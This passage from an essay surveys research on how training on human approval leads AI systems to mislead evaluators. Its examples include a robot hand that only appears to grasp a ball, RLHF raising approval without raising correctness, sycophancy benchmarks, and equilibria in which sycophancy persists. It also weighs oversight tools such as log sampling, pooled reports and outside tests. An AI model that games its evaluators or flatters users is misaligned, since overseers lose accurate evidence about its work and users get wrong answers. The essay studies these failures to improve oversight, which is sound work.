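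Something like this happened as early as 2017, when developers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved a hand that was only in front of the ball. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found the pattern in language models. On programming tasks, training raised human approval by 14.3 points but barely changed correctness, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proved that such failures can arise when evaluators see only part of what happened.

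Later work asked whether the ratings could still reveal what people want. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating each rating as a judgment of what the evaluator *believed* she saw. Suppose she values a grasp at 1 and a hand merely in front of the ball at 0. From the side, the second looks like the first, so she rates it 1. Attaching that rating to the hand's real position would wrongly imply that she values a hand in front at 1. The proposed method correctly infers that she values a grasp at 1, but it can't yet infer how she values a hand in front, because she has never believed she was looking at one. A film from above would provide that information, since she would see the gap and rate it 0. In general, the paper proves that one can recover her values if her beliefs, across everything she sees, cover all the combinations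 of features that can occur. It acknowledges that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly and proposes using AI models to approximate them, but it doesn't test this.

Approval can also mislead when people understand everything they see. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 percent of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6 percent, and the most sycophantic version 8.7 percent. About 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its comments on their emails. They rated the accuracy-first version lower on respect and satisfaction than the other three, and the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that extra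 sycophancy made a chatbot seem less useful and enjoyable.

Together, these results suggest that approval keeps models about as agreeable as they are now. Ratings fall when a model agrees less but don't rise when it agrees more. This is milder than models growing ever more flattering, but it also means that training on ratings alone won't remove their existing sycophancy.

The AI can also be the one that learns with a wrong model of its situation. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies Berk-Nash equilibrium to an AI agent that learns from rewards in this way. Sycophancy can then be stable even if honesty is rewarded more. In one of the paper's cases, sycophancy is rewarded at a rate of one half and honesty at a higher rate, and both are equilibria.

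### Many overseers, logs, tests and replacements

The theory's receiver learns alone from her advisor, but few overseers of AI systems work alone. A thousand overseers who pooled their reports could detect in a month the selection that a lone receiver of monthly grades took 74 years to detect. Pooling helps, however, only if somebody interprets the evidence correctly. If all thousand mistake polished answers for correct ones, pooling leads them to the wrong conclusion faster.

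Logs weaken the advisor's control over the evidence. The lone receiver would have had to wait decades for enough randomly picked grades, but an overseer with a complete record of an agent's work could draw a few dozen random entries in an afternoon. She still has to be able to read them, and the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* often stopped reviewing the information their tools provided because they were tired or there was too much of it. Reviewing a small random sample takes less effort than responding to a prompt for every action.

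Outside tests give overseers feedback that they don't get from daily work. Naveed and Fain's benchmark favored the version that stood by correct answers, but users rated that version lower. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 54 other models from eight companies, a comparison that no single user would make. A test result holds only for the kinds of question in the test, so an overseer who applies it to other kinds is again relying on an average.

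Finally, she can change advisors or put the same question to two of them. This would protect her well against a single dishonest advisor whose slant others don't share, but less well against a slant that competing products share. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market. Ko's seller treated buyers better when they were quick to leave, but those buyers left because a product had turned out bad. If Naveed and Fain's ratings indicate whom people would leave, chatbot users may instead be quickest to abandon the one that corrects them.
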